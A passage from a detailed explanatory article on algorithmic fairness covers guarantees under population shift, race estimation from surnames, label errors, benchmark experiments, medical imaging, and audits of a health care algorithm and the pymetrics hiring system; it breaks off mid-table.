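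Most of the improvement came from the cut-offs alone. When Asiaee and Aryan skipped the correction in the third step, the gap on the synthetic data was 2.3 points instead of 2.0. This is unsurprising, because counting how many people a model selects doesn't require knowing how their cases turn out. The correction also doesn't change the order of people within a group, so at any given selection rate the model selects the same people with or without it. The base-rate estimates only help to choose the common selection rate and predict the number of errors.

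This makes the method more robust for demographic parity than its assumption suggests. In the recession example, the formula would estimate the group's repayment rate at 18%, when the true rate is 60%. The lender could still equalise selection rates by counting, but its forecast of errors would be useless.

### Preparing for a different mix of people

The population's composition can also change. Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022) introduced Shifty for this case in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*. It is a Seldonian algorithm, so it may return no model.

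A change in the numbers of men and women doesn't affect the gap in their selection rates, because each rate is calculated within one gender. But the gap can change if the population shifts in some other respect, such as age:

| | Selection rate under 40 | Selection rate from 40 | Overall, if half are under 40 | Overall, if 80% are under 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 60% | 30% | 45% | 54% |
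| Men | 50% | 40% | 45% | 48% |

The model treats each kind of person exactly as before, but a gap of 6 points appears.

According to *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022), the developer must give Shifty the proportions in the new population, either exactly or as intervals. Shifty's final test then bounds the candidate model's unfairness in that population rather than the original one.

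If the developer knows the new proportions, reweighting the sample can give such a bound. For example, if half the sample is under 40 but 80% of the new population is, each younger person counts as 1.6 people and each older person as 0.4. The unequal weights make the estimate less precise, in this case increasing the margin for chance by about 17%.

If the developer knows only a range for the age mix, the bound has to cover the worst mix in that range. Suppose the share under 40 could be from 30% to 80%. The gap could then range from 4 points in men's favour to 6 points in women's favour, and the model passes only if both extremes are acceptable. In either case, the guarantee assumes that nothing changes within each age group.

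Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023), in *[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, repeated the original experiments on the Adult data and a Brazilian data set. They got roughly the same results but questioned some of the claims. Shifty and the methods it was compared with used different kinds of classifiers and training algorithms, which makes a fair comparison difficult. In theory Shifty works with any kind of model, but the original code supports only one optimisation method, which needs more time, computing power and data than the usual ones.

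Knowing the new population exactly doesn't guarantee the best result either. In an experiment from *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts* (2023), Shifty had the exact distribution of the test data and improved fairness. But training a new model on corrected data gave fairer results with similar or higher accuracy. Shifty was at a disadvantage because it could only choose among models trained on the original data.

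### Bounding the worst case

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, give a certificate for auditors who don't know how the population will change. It requires only a limit on the size of the change, measured by the Wasserstein distance. If each population is pictured as a pile of sand spread over the possible values of people's features, this distance is the least effort needed to reshape one pile into the other. The certificate is the largest fairness gap in any population within a chosen distance of the sample.

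Ehyaei and colleagues assign an infinite distance to any change in a person's group or outcome. All populations in the set therefore have the same base rates and group sizes as the sample. The bound covers changed features but not changed base rates, the opposite of the case Asiaee and Aryan studied. In their setting, group B's base rate doubled, which would put the new population outside the set however large the permitted distance.

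The simplest version allows each person's features to move by at most a fixed distance. Only people within that distance of the cut-off can then receive a different decision. In the worst case, everyone just below the cut-off in one group moves above it, and everyone just above it in the other group moves below. If 4% of each group is within that distance of the cut-off, half on each side, and the measured gap is 3 points, the worst-case gap is 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 points.

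This calculation requires each person's distance from the cut-off, so the auditor needs access to the model. Ehyaei and colleagues also give a simpler bound, which uses only the total share of people near the cut-off and divides it by the smaller group's share of the population. If the smaller group makes up 10%, the bound in this example is 3 + 4/0.1, or 43 points. It is so loose because it allows for everyone near the cut-off being in the smaller group.

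Choosing the distance is harder. If the auditor sets it too low, the future population may fall outside the set, and if the auditor sets it too high, the bound becomes uninformative. The proof that a bound from a sample also covers the true population doesn't help with this choice. That proof requires a minimum sample size, which depends on the number of parameters in the model.

Ehyaei and colleagues tested the bound on applications for home equity loans. They drew 1,000 records at random, trained a model, and compared the worst-case gap with the actual gap in the full data set. They did this 10,000 times. The worst-case gap was usually larger, as it should be. But the sample and the full data set came from the same population, so the experiment tests protection against an unlucky sample more than against a changed population.

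### Keeping the selection rate steady

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, argue that broad worst-case sets give uninformative bounds when only the mix of groups changes. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the training data but could make up anything from 10% to 90% of the new population. They calculate that a set defined by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between populations, needs a radius of 1.15 to include all these cases. By the same formula, a set of this radius also includes populations in which a model's error rate rises from 20% to 90%.

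Their own method considers only changes in the proportions of the groups. If a model selects 80% of group A and 40% of group B, its overall selection rate falls from 80% to 40% as the population changes from all A to all B. The overall rate stays constant exactly when the two groups' rates are equal, which is demographic parity.

Taturyan and colleagues also require the share of people the model selects overall to stay close to a target, for example 30%. This guarantee may be useful to an agency with a fixed number of places, but it doesn't reduce the gap between groups any further.

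The method reweights the data to imitate 30 mixes of groups and trains a simple model on each. An optimisation program then combines these models to minimise the estimated error while keeping the overall rate near the target in 60 test mixes. The developer needs group labels for training but not for later decisions, and has to specify only a range of possible mixes. The uncertainty in the guarantee shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows.

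They tested the method on census data, where the task was to predict income. The training data came from 80,000 people in California, and the test data from 11 other states, where between 68% and 95% of residents were White. The target was the average selection rate of an unconstrained model. All methods except the unconstrained model had a permitted gap of 1 point:

| Method | Accuracy | Average gap between racial groups | Largest distance of a state's selection rate from the target |
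|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained model | 75.1% | 12.2 points | 3.2 points |
| Agarwal and colleagues' training method | 76.0% | 7.9 points | 5.5 points |
| A post-processing method | 75.3% | 4.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Distributional stability | 76.4% | 5.2 points | 1.5 points |
| Shifty | 65.1% | 0.6 points | 40.3 points |

Only Shifty kept the average gap below 1 point in the new states, but it was 10 points less accurate than the unconstrained model. Shifty's large distance from the target is a less serious criticism, because it doesn't try to reach that target. On the COMPAS data, Shifty's accuracy was close to 50%, about chance level. These tests used the version for unknown proportions, which has to guard against many possible mixes.

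Distributional stability came closest to the target, but its average gap was five times the permitted gap. Sampling error may explain part of the difference. Taturyan and colleagues also acknowledge that the states differ in more than their racial mix, so the assumption behind the guarantee was false.

### Estimating race from surname and address

All these methods require group labels at some stage, but many organisations don't record race. Outside mortgage lending, for example, US lenders generally may not ask applicants about their race. Auditors often estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which Meta has used to check who sees its housing advertisements.

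BISG starts with census figures on the racial make-up of people who share a person's surname. It then multiplies the probability of each race by the share of that race's national population who live in the person's neighbourhood, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose, with invented numbers and only two groups, that 60% of people with the surname are Black and 40% are white, and that 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans live in the neighbourhood. The products are 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, so the probability that the person is Black is 1.8/2.2, or 82%.

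The method assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race. Even when this is true, 18% of the people with this surname and address are white, so an auditor who labels the whole group Black will mislabel those 18%.

### Random errors in group labels

Suppose two groups are equally large and an auditor puts a share e of each into the wrong group at random. If the true selection rates are a and b, the measured rates are:

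- People labelled A: (1 − e) × a + e × b
- People labelled B: (1 − e) × b + e × a

The difference between them is (1 − 2e) × (a − b), so the errors shrink the gap by a factor of 1 − 2e. In the hiring example from the first section, where the true rates were 50% and 32%, this has the following effect:

| Share labelled wrongly | Measured gap | Measured impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18 points | 0.64 |
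| 10% | 14.4 points | 0.70 |
| 25% | 9 points | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0 points | 1.00 |

With 25% of labels wrong, the impact ratio just passes the four-fifths threshold, although the true ratio is far below it.

An auditor who knows the label error rate e can recover the true gap by dividing the measured gap by 1 − 2e, but this also widens the margin of error. If e is 25%, a margin of 3 percentage points becomes 6.

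The distortion is worse for small groups. If a minority makes up 10% of the population and the auditor mislabels 10% of each group, half of the people labelled as minority members belong to the majority. The measured gap is then 49% of the true one.

Random errors in group labels also weaken guarantees. A model with a measured gap of zero still has a true gap of zero, but with equal groups and an error rate of 25%, a limit of 5 points on the measured gap allows a true gap of 10 points. *Noise-Tolerant Fair Classification* (Lamy, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) showed that developers can compensate by setting a stricter limit if they can estimate the error rates.

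### Errors related to the outcome

Errors from BISG are unlikely to be random, because where people live is related to their income. Suppose a lender receives applications from 100 people in group A and 100 in group B, and approves 50 and 40 of them. The true gap is 10 points. The auditor labels everyone in A correctly but mistakes 20 members of B for members of A, because they live in neighbourhoods where most people belong to A. The measured gap depends on how many of those 20 the lender approved:

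| Approved among the 20 | Approval rate, labelled A | Approval rate, labelled B | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 66 of 120, or 55% | 24 of 80, or 30% | 25 points |
| 4 | 54 of 120, or 45% | 36 of 80, or 45% | 0 points |

Both cases have the same number of wrong labels, but one audit greatly overstates the gap and the other misses it completely. Knowing the error rate is therefore not enough to correct the result.

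In *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019), Chen, Kallus and colleagues studied this problem with mortgage applications, estimating applicants' race from their locations. When they assigned people to a race whose probability exceeded a cut-off, they generally overstated the disparity, by an amount that depended strongly on the cut-off.

They also tried using the probabilities as weights, so that someone with an 82% chance of being Black counts as 0.82 of a Black applicant and 0.18 of a white one. This tended to understate the disparity. Suppose 100 applicants share a surname and a neighbourhood, half of them Black and half white. If the lender approves 40% of the Black applicants and 60% of the white ones, the weighted estimate of the approval rate is 50% for both races, because the auditor can't tell the applicants apart.

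In later work, Kallus, Mao and Zhou showed that such data usually can't determine the true disparity, and calculated the range of values that the data allow. In the last example, the auditor knows only that the lender approved 50 of the 100 people, so the lender could have approved all the Black applicants and none of the white ones, or the reverse. The range is narrow only if surname and address almost determine race, or if the lender approves nearly everyone or nearly no one with a given surname and address.

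## Experiments on benchmark datasets

The proofs described so far show what a method achieves if its assumptions hold, but not which method works best on real data. Researchers usually study this with benchmark datasets such as Adult and COMPAS, which are public collections of records containing each person's features, group and outcome. They train models on part of the data and measure accuracy and fairness on the rest.

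Benchmark datasets make methods easy to compare because each is tested on the same people. They also contain an outcome for everyone, including people a real employer would have rejected, so researchers can calculate true positive rates directly.

But this design makes several of the seven assumptions from the first section true by construction. A random split gives the training and test data the same population, every record lists a group, the prediction counts as the decision, and the model doesn't change. The recorded outcome counts as the truth, even if it is a poor proxy for what it is meant to measure. Because real conditions are usually harder, a bad result on a benchmark is more informative than a good one, which shows only that the method works under favourable conditions.

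### Which method works best

There are three types of fairness methods. Pre-processing changes the training data, for example by giving some records more weight. In-processing builds the fairness requirement into training, as Agarwal and colleagues did. Post-processing changes a trained model's outputs or cut-offs.

Many researchers assumed that post-processing was the weakest of these approaches because it is so simple. Biswas and Rajan (2020), in *Do the Machine Learning Models on a Crowd Sourced Platform Exhibit Bias?*, applied seven fairness methods to 40 highly rated models from Kaggle, a website where people share data and models. They found that post-processing often reduced performance, and they preferred pre-processing in most cases.

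Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argued that comparisons with post-processing often contain two errors. The first is comparing methods that tolerate different gaps in error rates between groups. Post-processing usually makes these rates exactly equal, while other methods leave a gap and so lose less accuracy. The second is comparing methods that start from different models. A new method may look better than post-processing only because its underlying model was more accurate.

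Their solution is a technique they call unprocessing. It takes a model that a fairness method has produced and chooses the cut-off for each group that gives the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. This reveals how accurate the model's scores are without the constraint. Researchers can then post-process any two models to the same tolerance and compare them. Here is an example with invented numbers, where the gap is the largest difference between groups in either true or false positive rates:

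| | Model A, ordinary training | Model B, fairness built into training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82% accuracy, 15-point gap | 79% accuracy, 5-point gap |
| Unprocessed | 82% accuracy, 15-point gap | 81% accuracy, 12-point gap |
| Post-processed to a 5-point gap | 80% accuracy | 79% accuracy |

In the first row, A is more accurate and B is fairer, so neither is clearly better. The other rows show that A has the better scores and that post-processing A gives a more accurate model than B at the same gap.

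Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models on each of five large census datasets, with 50 versions of each of 20 methods. The methods combined four standard types of model with five fairness methods or with none. They picked the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing, post-processed it to a range of tolerances, and compared the results with all 1,000 original models on held-out data. Including further tests, they trained 11,000 models on six datasets in 11 scenarios. In every scenario, post-processing the most accurate model matched or beat all the other methods, within the margin of error.

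Hardt helped invent post-processing, but the code and results are public, and the comparison gave the competing methods an advantage. Among 1,000 models, some will do well on the held-out data by luck, and the single post-processed model had to match those too.

Other fairness methods can still be useful. On three of the five census datasets, the most accurate model came from a pre-processing or in-processing method. Cruz and Hardt suggest that some of these methods may have predicted better partly because they used more computation. Agarwal and colleagues' method, for example, took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model.

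The finding is also compatible with the 2017 proof that a post-processed model can be far worse than the best fair one, because that proof concerns specially constructed cases. In theory, post-processing is close to optimal when a model's scores are already close to the best possible, and Cruz and Hardt think this condition probably holds for their census data. They did not test images or text, where it may not hold, or criteria other than equalized odds.

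Post-processing requires knowing each person's group at the time of the decision, so a lender that isn't allowed to ask applicants about their race can't use it to correct racial gaps, however well it performs on benchmarks.

*Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested fairness methods on synthetic data made with differential privacy, a technique that adds noise to limit what anyone can learn about a single person. Pre-processing and post-processing reduced bias more than in-processing did. In-processing largely preserved accuracy but reduced bias only modestly and inconsistently. An overview, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), still takes the older view that in-processing typically gives the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

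A method can also do well on its fairness measure and still do harm. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) examined six methods that a college could apply to a vendor's early-warning system, which predicts which students are struggling. One method equalised true positive rates between men and women by classifying many more struggling students as "on track", so they would never appear on their advisers' dashboards. Two others, as implemented in the study, treated the smaller group as disadvantaged. International students were the smaller group but already received more favourable predictions than domestic students, so both methods favoured the group that was ahead.

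### When fairness disappears on new data

Agrawal, Pfisterer and colleagues (2020), in *Debiasing classifiers*, asked whether improvements in fairness last when a model is used on new people from the same population. They ran nine experiments, each on a different dataset, with one pre-processing and two post-processing methods. They repeated each experiment on 100 splits into training and test data, whereas many studies use only a few.

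The results varied widely from split to split. In nearly all the experiments, the corrected model was less fair on the test data than the original model for some splits. In four experiments, none of the methods achieved full fairness.

Agrawal and colleagues explain the variation by the way fairness measures work. Accuracy is an average over everyone, but a fairness gap compares two groups, and the estimate for a small group depends on few people. Suppose a test includes 1,000 qualified applicants and the model accepts 60% of them in each group. The typical chance error, or standard error, is then:

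| Quantity | Size of the two groups | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Overall true positive rate | Any | 1.5 points |
| Gap between the groups | 500 and 500 | 3.1 points |
| Gap between the groups | 950 and 50 | 7.1 points |

A method that tries to close the measured gap in the training data responds partly to noise, and more so if one group is small. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the variance from the fairness requirement is inversely proportional to a group's share of the population. Their experiments on synthetic data fit this pattern.

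Besides noise, the failures reflect a mismatch between the fairness criteria the methods target and those the experiments measured. The pre-processing method aims at demographic parity, which none of the nine experiments measured. One of the post-processing methods aims at equalized odds, but six experiments measured either predictive parity or the false omission rate, the share of rejected people who were qualified. Equalized odds doesn't control either of these and can conflict with them when base rates differ. All four experiments without full fairness are among those six. The variation between splits supports the noise explanation better than the average results do.

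These findings are compatible with those of Cruz and Hardt, whose census datasets had 0.6 to 2.3 million records. German Credit, one of the datasets in the 2020 experiments, has only 1,000. Agrawal and colleagues suggest correcting a model only partly when data are scarce. Partial correction gave fairer results on new data than full correction in 12 of 27 combinations of experiment and method.

### Luck in training

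Chance during training can also make two models differ in fairness. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained the same neural network 50 times on the same census data to predict income. Overall performance hardly changed between runs, but the gap in error rates between women and men varied a lot, even when the training included a fairness method.

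A neural network starts from random numbers and then goes through the training data many times, in a new random order each time. Ganesh and colleagues varied these two sources of chance separately and found that data order was the main cause of differences in fairness scores between runs. Runs with the same data order but different starting numbers had almost the same fairness scores throughout training, with an average correlation of 0.94, while the correlation was only 0.04 for runs with the same starting numbers but different data orders.

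The most recent records influence the model most, and small groups are the most sensitive to this influence. Women with high incomes, the smallest group in these data, were almost twice as likely as members of any other group to have their predictions change at least once in the later stages of training.

This sensitivity also makes fairness scores easy to manipulate. Ganesh and colleagues trained finished models for one more pass through the data, with equal numbers of high-income and low-income women in the last records. This reduced the gap about as much as established fairness methods did. A different order widened it, with little effect on overall accuracy. A vendor could therefore pass a fairness test by choosing a convenient order or a lucky run. To guard against this, a tester can measure fairness after each pass instead of only at the end. The scores from the passes of a single run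 had almost the same distribution as the scores from many separate runs, and required far less training.

Chance also affects predictions about individuals. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 101 models on random resamples of the same training data and counted how often the models agreed about each person. Their measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two randomly chosen models make the same prediction for a given person. It is 1 if all 101 models agree and about 0.5 if they split 51 to 50.

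On the COMPAS data, about half of the people in the test set had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means that at most 82 of the 101 models made the same prediction about each of them. For almost a quarter of the test set, self-consistency was close to 0.5, so the models split almost evenly on whether these people would reoffend. Yet the average gaps in error rates between racial groups were small, which shows that a model can be close to fair by group measures while its predictions about many individuals are arbitrary.

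Cooper and colleagues then let the models vote and made no prediction for anyone whose self-consistency was below 0.75. They found only small gaps between groups on almost every benchmark, even though they used no fairness method. On COMPAS, the gap in false positive rates was between 1.8 and 3 points. They conclude that much of the unfairness reported in benchmark studies may come from relying on a few unstable models.

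This doesn't refute ProPublica's audit, which measured the scores COMPAS gave defendants, whereas Cooper and colleagues trained new models on the same records. The small gaps they found after voting also cover only the people for whom the system made a prediction. With one type of model, almost half of the people in the COMPAS test set would have received no prediction. Somebody would still have to decide those cases, which are the hardest. On the Adult data, the average model was wrong about 17% of people overall, but close to 40% of those for whom the system made no prediction.

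### The datasets themselves

The Adult data come from a 1994 survey by the US Census Bureau, and more than 300 papers on fairness had used them by 2021. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) showed that results on these data depend heavily on the task's income threshold of $50,000.

Models trained on the Adult dataset predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. In 1994, about 24% of Americans with an income earned that much, but only 12% of Black people and 11% of women did. A model can therefore be right about 89% of women by predicting that none of them earned more than $50,000. An ordinary model trained on the dataset was 93% accurate for women and 91% for Black people, compared with 85% overall. This is unusual, because models are often less accurate for disadvantaged groups.

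Ding and colleagues reconstructed the data with each person's actual income and repeated the experiments with other thresholds. Achieving demographic parity reduced accuracy much more at thresholds near $25,000 than near $50,000. A researcher who tests a method only on the original task may therefore conclude that fairness reduces accuracy less than it usually does.

The other popular benchmarks have problems too. Cruz and Hardt avoided COMPAS because of errors in how the data were gathered, and German Credit because it is small, dates from the 1970s and doesn't let researchers recover each person's sex.

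To replace Adult, Ding and colleagues built five prediction tasks from newer census surveys, covering income, employment, health insurance, moving house and travel time to work. Each task is available for every US state and Puerto Rico, for each year from 2014 to 2018. Ganesh and colleagues used these data, as did Cruz and Hardt.

The results varied greatly by place. Post-processing for demographic parity reduced accuracy by less than 1 point in some states and by close to 5 in others. A model that satisfied demographic parity in one state often violated it in another. Even the choice between one national correction and a separate one for each state made a difference:

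| Post-processing for demographic parity | Accuracy across the US | Gap between white and Black people |
|---|---|---|
| One national model and correction | 79.2% | 0.3 points |
| Separate model and correction for each state | 80.2% | −0.6 points |

Over time, the results were more stable. Models trained on national data from 2014 became slightly less accurate by 2018, but their demographic parity gaps stayed almost constant. The 2022 study in the previous section found that gaps could widen between the same two years, but it looked at individual states, and changes in different states may cancel out in national data.

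### From one hospital to another

Medical images allow a stricter test because hospitals in different places have collected images for the same diagnoses. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

Ordinary models had large gaps even in Boston. Their rate of missed enlarged hearts, for example, differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. Several training methods closed this gap in Boston with little loss of overall performance. For some tasks, however, reducing the gap in error rates made calibration less equal across groups, which is consistent with the impossibility theorems.

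The models that performed best in Boston generally also performed best elsewhere, but the fairest models in Boston were not generally the fairest elsewhere. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of a diagnostic task and a patient characteristic, such as age or race. In five of them, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak. For age and fluid around the lungs, however, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was 0.98.

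*The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023 preprint) shows how a gap between groups' error rates can appear when a model is used on data from another place. A model from California predicted whether an X-ray was free of disease. On X-rays from California, it wrongly declared sick women and sick men healthy at almost the same rate. On X-rays from Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 points for women but only 0.8 for men, which created a gap of about 3 points. The nearly equal error rates in California did not prevent this, because they don't limit how much each group's rate can change on other data.

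A hospital may have to choose a model before it has data from the place where the model will be used. Yang and colleagues compared several selection rules for this situation in 42 settings, considering only models that performed well overall. On average, the gaps outside Boston were smaller when they chose models whose internal representation of an X-ray contained the least information about the patient's age, sex or race than when they chose the model with the smallest gap in Boston. Such models may depend less on patterns that link a group to a disease in only one hospital. Because the result is an average, it does not guarantee a smaller gap at a particular hospital.

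The problem persists in more capable models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* evaluates a newer model that combines images with text and can detect many diseases without separate training for each. On five public collections of chest X-rays, the model missed disease more often in groups such as Black women, and its gaps between groups were consistently larger than those in board-certified radiologists' diagnoses.

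### Differences and ratios

Most of these experiments measure unfairness as a difference in percentage points, but Agrawal and colleagues used a ratio. This choice can change whether a model is judged fair. Suppose a model wrongly flags 2% of the Black defendants who would not reoffend and 1% of the white defendants who would not. The difference is 1 percentage point, but the error rate for Black defendants is twice as high.

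This example comes from Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*. They define the relative gap as 1 minus the smaller rate divided by the larger, which is the same as:

relative gap = difference / larger rate

In the example, the relative gap is 0.01/0.02, or 50%. The larger rate can't exceed 1, so the relative gap is always at least as big as the difference. Limiting the relative gap to 10% therefore also keeps the difference within 10 percentage points. The reverse is not true, since the difference in the example is only 1 point.

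Yeh and colleagues recommend ratios unless the application gives a reason to prefer differences. They also asked five groups of researchers why they had used differences, and all five said it was because earlier papers had.

Ratios have a weakness too, because they depend on which outcome one counts. In the example, the model correctly leaves 98% of one group and 99% of the other alone. The ratio of these rates is 0.99, which looks almost perfectly fair, but the difference is still 1 percentage point. Chance can also distort ratios of small rates, since a few extra errors can double them.

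The mortgage data that Cooper and colleagues studied show how much the choice can matter. These are the false negative rates for applicants in New York in 2017:

| | Hispanic or Latino | Not Hispanic or Latino | Difference | Larger rate ÷ smaller rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average single model | 10.1% | 9.4% | 0.7 points | 1.07 |
| Voting, with no prediction in unclear cases | 3.3% | 2.2% | 1.1 points | 1.50 |

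Voting greatly reduced the error rate in both groups, and Cooper and colleagues describe the remaining difference between them as extremely low. However, the groups became much less equal when compared by the ratio of their error rates. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither the difference nor the ratio shows the fall in the error rate, which may matter most to an applicant.

A model can meet a fairness guarantee but fail an audit if one measures the difference between selection rates and the other measures their ratio. Developers often prove that selection rates differ by no more than a few percentage points, while the four-fifths rule requires the lower rate to be at least 80% of the higher. A model that selects 10% of one group and 6% of another meets a 5-point limit on the difference, but its impact ratio is 0.6, below the threshold of 0.8.

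## Records of real decisions: hospital care and job screening

A few researchers have obtained records of how systems in use scored real patients or job applicants, whereas benchmark experiments test newly trained models on old records. Studies of a health care algorithm and a hiring company both found large racial disparities in systems that looked fair by another reasonable measure.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

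Many US health systems run care management programs that give patients with complex health problems extra help from nurses and more appointments. Places are limited, so an algorithm scores patients by their expected needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used commercial algorithm at a large academic hospital, using scores, medical records and insurance claims for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

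The algorithm did not use race. It used a year of insurance claims to predict each patient's medical costs in the next year, and it did this about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, actual costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

But Black patients were sicker at the same score. At the 97th percentile they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anaemia and kidney failure.

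Both findings can be true because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues list several possible reasons, including poor transport, competing demands from work, lower trust in doctors and discrimination, but their data can't show how much each contributes.

As an invented example, suppose each chronic condition leads to $5,000 of spending on a white patient and $4,000 on a Black patient. An algorithm that predicts costs perfectly and selects everyone above $19,000 will accept white patients with at least four conditions but Black patients only if they have at least five.

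A developer could have proved that this hospital's scores were approximately calibrated for cost, but the proof would not have held for illness, because cost was a proxy label whose relation to illness differed by race. More data or a more accurate model would not have helped, since better predictions of cost also reproduce the difference in spending. An auditor could find the problem only by comparing the scores with something other than cost, in this case medical records.

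### What a different label changes

Obermeyer and colleagues measured the disparity by simulating a fairer selection. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of patients the hospital selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A real algorithm would probably produce a smaller change, because the simulation used records of illnesses from the same year that the scores were meant to predict, which would not be available when a real algorithm made its predictions.

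A second experiment shows what a change of label can achieve in practice. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way, except that each predicted a different outcome, and tested them on patients they had kept out of training. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each model put in the top 3%:

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of selected patients |
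|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of selected patients who were Black was almost twice as high with the model that predicted chronic conditions as with the one that predicted total costs. The chronic-conditions model was also better at finding sick patients, though it was worse at finding expensive ones.

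Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions and could have corrected the disparity, but they mostly didn't. Of the patients who entered the program, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random among those with similar scores would have made the share 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the highest predicted number of chronic conditions would have made the share 29.2%.

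Obermeyer and colleagues then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the label to a combination of health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. They planned to use an improved label in a later version of the algorithm. The researchers also offered other developers free help, according to NIHCM, a health care research foundation. The 84% reduction comes from a test on past data, so it doesn't show how many more Black patients later received care.

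A proxy label can also make some inputs harmful. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to care management to study the choice of inputs. Suppose people who live near a hospital visit it more often but are no sicker than others. Including distance from the hospital improves the model's predictions of cost, but makes its scores a worse guide to illness because they rise for everyone who lives nearby.

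### How pymetrics checked its hiring models

The hiring company pymetrics scores job applicants for employers using 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and processing speed. For each job, at least 50 of the employer's current staff play the same games, and a model learns to distinguish them from other players. It then recommends the applicants whose play most resembles the staff's.

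pymetrics promised that every model would satisfy the four-fifths rule before an employer used it. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe the check:

1. The company assembles a reference group, typically of more than 10,000 past players who reported their gender and race, with each group equally represented.
2. The model scores these players, and the company calculates each group's selection rate at two cut-offs, the 50th and 70th percentiles.
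3. It divides the lowest group's rate by the highest group's, separately for gender and race.
4. If the ratio is at least 0.8 at both cut-offs, the model can go into use. Otherwise the company looks for a fairer combination of game features, and if it finds none, it releases no model.

Suppose a model selects 55% of white players and 46% of Black players at the lower cut-off, a ratio of 0.84. At the higher cut-off it selects 34% and 26%, a ratio of 0.76, so it fails.

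Like a Seldonian algorithm, this procedure tests a finished model and may reject it, but it adds no margin for sampling error. With 2,000 people in each racial group, a measured ratio of 0.80 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.05. The search also tries many combinations of features on the same reference group, which makes the selected model look somewhat fairer than it is. Even without these problems, the check would cover only people like those in the reference group.

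### What the 2021 audit verified

Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University audited the check in the summer of 2020. pymetrics funded the audit through a grant to the university. To protect their independence, the auditors received the money before they delivered their findings and kept the right to publish unfavourable results. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the paper, but the auditors state that these employees did not alter the methods or results.

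The auditors read the source code and the records of seven client projects, including the full data for one. They found that the code calculated the impact ratio correctly for two genders and five racial or ethnic groups, and that the models did not use gender or race as inputs. They also tried to get a biased model through by supplying manipulated data about an employer's staff, but the code always caught or corrected it.

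Some players skip games, and pymetrics filled the gaps with the median value for all players. Wilson and colleagues found that the amount of missing data differed between racial groups, so using the median could have distorted the test. But when they filled the gaps in other ways, the model they examined still passed.

The auditors found that pymetrics' software allowed an employee to release a model without testing it. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second employee, which the auditors considered reasonable.

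The audit left out several matters that affect real applicants:

- Wilson and colleagues agreed beforehand not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or examine combinations of groups, such as Black women.
- They did not investigate whether the games predict job performance.
- They could not directly check whether the reference group resembled the people who would apply for a given job. It came from applicants to earlier clients, and included only those who had answered a voluntary survey.
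- They did not audit the company's yearly tests of models on real applicants, although they considered these tests a reasonable safeguard in case the reference group was unrepresentative.

The audit is therefore good evidence that pymetrics carried out its standard check as described, but it did not measure how often the models recommended real applicants from each group.

### Four million applications

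In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) measured this with pymetrics' own records. The company gave them data on 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022, but had no veto over the findings.

Following the company's advice, they counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. When they combined all positions, every group's impact ratio was above 0.8. They then calculated a ratio for each position separately, leaving out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race:

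| Group | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions analysed | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to these positions |
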